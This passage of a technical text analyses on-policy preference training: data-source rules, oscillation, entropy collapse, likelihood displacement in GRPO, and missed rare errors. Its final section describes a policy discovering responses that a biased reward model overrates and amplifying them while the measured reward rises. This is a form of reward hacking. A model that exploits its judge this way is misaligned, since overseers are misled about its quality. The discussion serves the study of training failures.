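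Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of training. In the "preference injection" stage, a model hasn't yet learned what the judge values and benefits most from diverse responses. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it can already produce good responses and benefits most from high-quality ones. To tell which stage a model is in, they use the preference model to compare that model's responses with the dataset's. If the dataset's responses win more often, the model is still in the injection stage. This rule correctly predicted the better source in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses.

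The rule depends only on whose responses the judge prefers. Better responses did make better training data in the QRPO experiments, but a further test with Zephyr suggests that they don't always. Sun and colleagues generated pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose responses beat UltraFeedback's chosen ones in about 59% of comparisons. In the first round, training on these pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by only 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback's pairs.

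They attribute UltraFeedback's advantage to diversity, which they measure as the difference between the log-probabilities a model assigns to the two responses in a pair. This measures contrast within a pair more than variety across the dataset. They also recorded this difference during training, and training itself pushes the two log-probabilities apart. Still, the result fits the refusal experiment, in which pairs of similar responses taught the models the wrong thing.

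Sun and colleagues also dispute that on-policy data help because they match the current policy's distribution. If that were the main factor, they argue, Phi-2 should not have got worse when trained on its own responses and better when trained on those of distant models. This is a good objection to the claim that on-policy data always produce the better model. It is weak evidence about whether fresh samples limit drift, because win rates don't measure where probability mass moved, and each round used responses sampled only at its start.

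One of their comparisons even provides weak evidence that matching the policy helps. After a round of training on UltraFeedback, Zephyr's length-adjusted win rate rose 12.5 points when it trained on its own responses and 8.6 points when it trained on Llama's, although Llama had the higher win rate at that point. But without the length adjustment, both runs had a win rate of about 37%.

A round of training on a model's own responses can also sharply lower a strong model's win rate. With SLiC-HF, another preference loss, Llama's win rate rose to 28.9% after a round on UltraFeedback, then dropped to 12.7% after a round on its own responses, even though these were the recommended choice under the rule. Sun and colleagues suspect that the loss function caused the drop, since DPO showed no such collapse.

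### Oscillation over many rounds

Repeated sampling creates a feedback loop, because each policy generates the data that shape the next one. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse this loop for IPO, assuming that every round reaches its exact optimum. If $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, as elsewhere in this text, the update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(i)\;\propto\;\pi_t(i)^{\alpha}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)^{1-\alpha}\;e^{w_t(i)/\beta}.$$

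Here $w_t(i)$ is the chance that response $i$ beats a response sampled in round $t$. A fraction $\lambda$ of those samples comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how closely the reference policy follows the current one, from staying fixed at $\alpha = 0$ to being replaced every round at $\alpha = 1$.

The loop can fail to settle if preferences are circular, which the Bradley-Terry model rules out. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability $\tfrac12 + a$, and both the original reference policy and the fixed source are uniform. The uniform policy is then a resting point, but Chen and colleagues prove that it is unstable when

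$$\alpha^2+\frac{\lambda^2a^2}{3\beta^2}>1.$$

For example, if judges prefer each winner 70% of the time, then $a = 0.2$. The left side is then 1.33 when $\beta = 0.1$, the reference is fixed and all samples are fresh. In the table, the loop starts slightly away from the uniform policy.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
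| 3 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

When A is common, C wins most often and gains probability. B then becomes the best reply, followed by A again. After four rounds, A is again the most probable, with a higher probability than it started with. Each set of labels is correct and fresh, but training on it changes the policy so much that those labels no longer apply.

Chen and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees convergence to a single policy from any starting point, whatever the preferences:

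$$\alpha+\frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\big\lVert P-\tfrac12\big\rVert<1.$$

$P$ is the table of pairwise win probabilities, and the norm is the largest singular value of $P$ after subtracting one half from every entry. The norm is about 0.35 in the example. Taking half of the samples from the fixed source lowers the left side from 1.73 to 0.87, which restores stability. Doubling $\beta$ has the same effect. If $\alpha = 1$, no amount of mixing helps, because the left side is at least 1.

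### Loss of entropy

Consistent preferences cause a different problem when the reference policy is replaced every round. The policy approaches one that always gives the top-ranked response, and its entropy goes to zero. This happens if the preferences are what Chen and colleagues call strongly transitive, meaning that they follow a ranking and a response beats those further below it at least as reliably as those just below it. Bradley-Terry preferences always meet this condition.

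If the reference moves only part of the way each round, the policy stops short of that extreme but can still come very close to it. Suppose there are two responses, judges prefer A to B 70% of the time, and the original reference policy gives each one half. The policy comes to rest when the log of A's odds against B equals

$$\frac{0.2}{\beta(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, A ends up with 88% of the probability if the reference is fixed and 98% if $\alpha = 0.5$. With $\alpha = 0.9$, B's probability is about 2 in a billion, although 30% of judges prefer it.

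Using fresh samples makes no difference in this example. For larger sets of responses, Chen and colleagues find that $\lambda/[\beta(1-\alpha)]$ drives the collapse. But their lower bound on the top response's probability contains a factor of $1-\lambda$, so it is weak when nearly all samples are fresh.

Concentrating probability on the best response makes later drift harder to correct, because the samples then contain few alternatives. The concentration is not itself drift, because the data favour that response.

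Chen and colleagues tested the theory on HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, without training a language model. They built tables of preferences among four responses to the same prompt, randomly choosing which quality to compare for each pair. They kept 118 circular tables and 4,924 strongly transitive ones, and ran the update for 3,000 rounds on each. A faster-moving reference or a larger $\lambda/\beta$ increased oscillation on the circular tables and lowered entropy on the strongly transitive ones. They report the same qualitative behaviour for DPO.

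A real training run takes a limited number of gradient steps per round and lasts far fewer rounds, so these failures may appear later or not at all. The analysis is more useful for choosing settings, and it supports using a mostly fixed reference, a stronger penalty and some data from a fixed source. The advice on the reference conflicts with the results of Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs.

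### Displacement in reinforcement learning

Correct responses can lose probability in reinforcement learning even when every sample comes from the current model. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied this in GRPO in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. They sampled eight answers to each mathematics question and kept the questions that had both correct and incorrect answers. For each of these, they made one update, measured how the log-probabilities of the correct answers had changed, and reset the model before the next question. Stale data cannot explain the results, because they updated the same model that generated the answers.

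In a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, correct answers lost probability on a significant portion of the questions. In two Qwen models, correct answers barely gained probability on many questions. Deng and colleagues call both outcomes "lazy likelihood displacement", a broader term than likelihood displacement because it includes small increases. When the researchers removed the negative gradient, correct answers usually gained much more probability, though on some questions in one Qwen model they gained less.

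GRPO's normalisation contributes to the imbalance. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If seven of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets a weight of +0.38 and the incorrect one gets −2.65, which is seven times as large in magnitude.

They propose that the cause is the coupling Razin and colleagues found in DPO. Incorrect answers often share most of their reasoning with correct ones, and GRPO penalises every token in an incorrect answer equally. On the questions where correct answers gained the least probability, the incorrect answers were often nearly right. A score based on the similarity of hidden states identified five or six of the ten worst-affected questions in two models, compared with about two by chance.

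*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, a 2025 paper on models that use external tools, similarly concludes that pushing down the probability of an incorrect response does more harm to correct responses when the incorrect response resembles a correct one or when the model assigns it a low probability. On-policy sampling makes unlikely errors less frequent in the data, but it doesn't weaken the push when one does appear.

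Deng and colleagues' remedy stops penalising the tokens in incorrect answers that most affect the correct ones. It increased the likelihood gain of correct answers on all the questions tested. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests after full training runs on the MATH dataset.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
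| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |

The improvements over GRPO are small and depend on few questions. For the 3B model, most of the gain comes from one test, where the score rose from 35.0% to 47.5%, which would be five more correct answers out of 40. Removing the negative gradient entirely lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 1.3 points, so correct answers can gain more probability at each update without the model becoming more accurate.

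These experiments show that on-policy updates can move probability away from correct responses, at least in small models. This isn't enough to establish drift, because Deng and colleagues didn't measure which responses gained the probability, and it may have gone to other correct answers. They also reset the model after each update, so the log-probability measurements don't show whether these decreases accumulate over a run or later updates reverse them.

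### Responses the samples miss

On-policy training can act directly only on responses that it samples. A response with a probability of 1% is absent from eight samples 92% of the time, and from 64 samples 53% of the time. If its probability is 1 in 10,000, it is absent from eight samples 99.9% of the time.

According to *ANCORA* (2026), GRPO with few samples lowers the probability of the particular errors in the batch instead of spreading the reduction over all invalid responses. The paper argues that, over many steps, the policy learns to avoid those errors without moving away from invalid responses in general. It compares GRPO with an ideal update that treats all invalid responses as equally likely. Even unlimited samples from the policy would not match that ideal.

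More samples would not fully solve the problem, because a rare bad response can gain probability even under the exact average update. Suppose a policy gives the correct answer 10% of the time, a common mistake 80%, a rare mistake 1% and another wrong answer 9%. The correct answer has a reward of 1 and the others have a reward of 0. If each answer has its own score, one average REINFORCE step with $\eta = 1$ changes the probabilities as follows.

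| | Correct answer | Common mistake | Rare mistake | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10.0% | 80.0% | 1.00% | 9.0% |
| After | 11.6% | 78.0% | 1.05% | 9.4% |

When training lowers the probability of the common mistake, some of that probability goes to the rare one. Training also pushes the rare mistake down directly, but at a probability of 1% this push is too weak to cancel the gain. In this setting, rare mistakes start to lose probability once the correct answer has a probability of roughly one half. Until then, on-policy sampling limits their growth only if they become common enough for the direct push to have a real effect.

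Shared parameters can help or hurt. If the same kind of mistake occurs on many prompts, the model can learn from the prompts where it appears. With 10,000 prompts and eight samples each, a mistake that occurs once in 10,000 responses would appear about eight times. If a mistake with the same rate is specific to one prompt, training will probably never sample it, but if a million users asked that question after release, about 100 would receive the mistake.

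### Errors by the judge

Fresh samples correct drift only if the judge recognises bad responses. Random errors do limited harm. If a judge prefers one response 73% of the time and one label in ten is then flipped at random, that response still wins 68% of comparisons. Consistent errors do more harm because every new batch repeats them.

Suppose all responses to a prompt are equally good, but the reward model overrates one of them by 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies that response's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A response that starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 ends with 69%. With $\beta = 0.5$, it ends with only 0.07%, but the stronger penalty also limits genuine improvements.

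On-policy sampling can make drift worse when the judge overrates a response. If a fixed dataset lacks that response, the judge never rewards it during training. A policy that keeps sampling will eventually produce it, receive a high reward and produce it more often. This looks like successful training because the measured reward rises too.

Automatic checkers can also underrate good responses. In one of Deng and colleagues' examples, a model reached the right answer but didn't present it in the required format, so the checker gave it no reward and GRPO lowered the probability of the whole response, including the correct reasoning.

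Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their rule for choosing data depends on the judge in the same way. If the preference model is biased, the rule selects the data that best serve the biased preferences. Collecting more samples or refreshing them more often wouldn't reveal the bias, because the same model would label the new samples. Detecting it requires a judge not involved in training, like the larger preference model that Tang and colleagues used to evaluate their policies.
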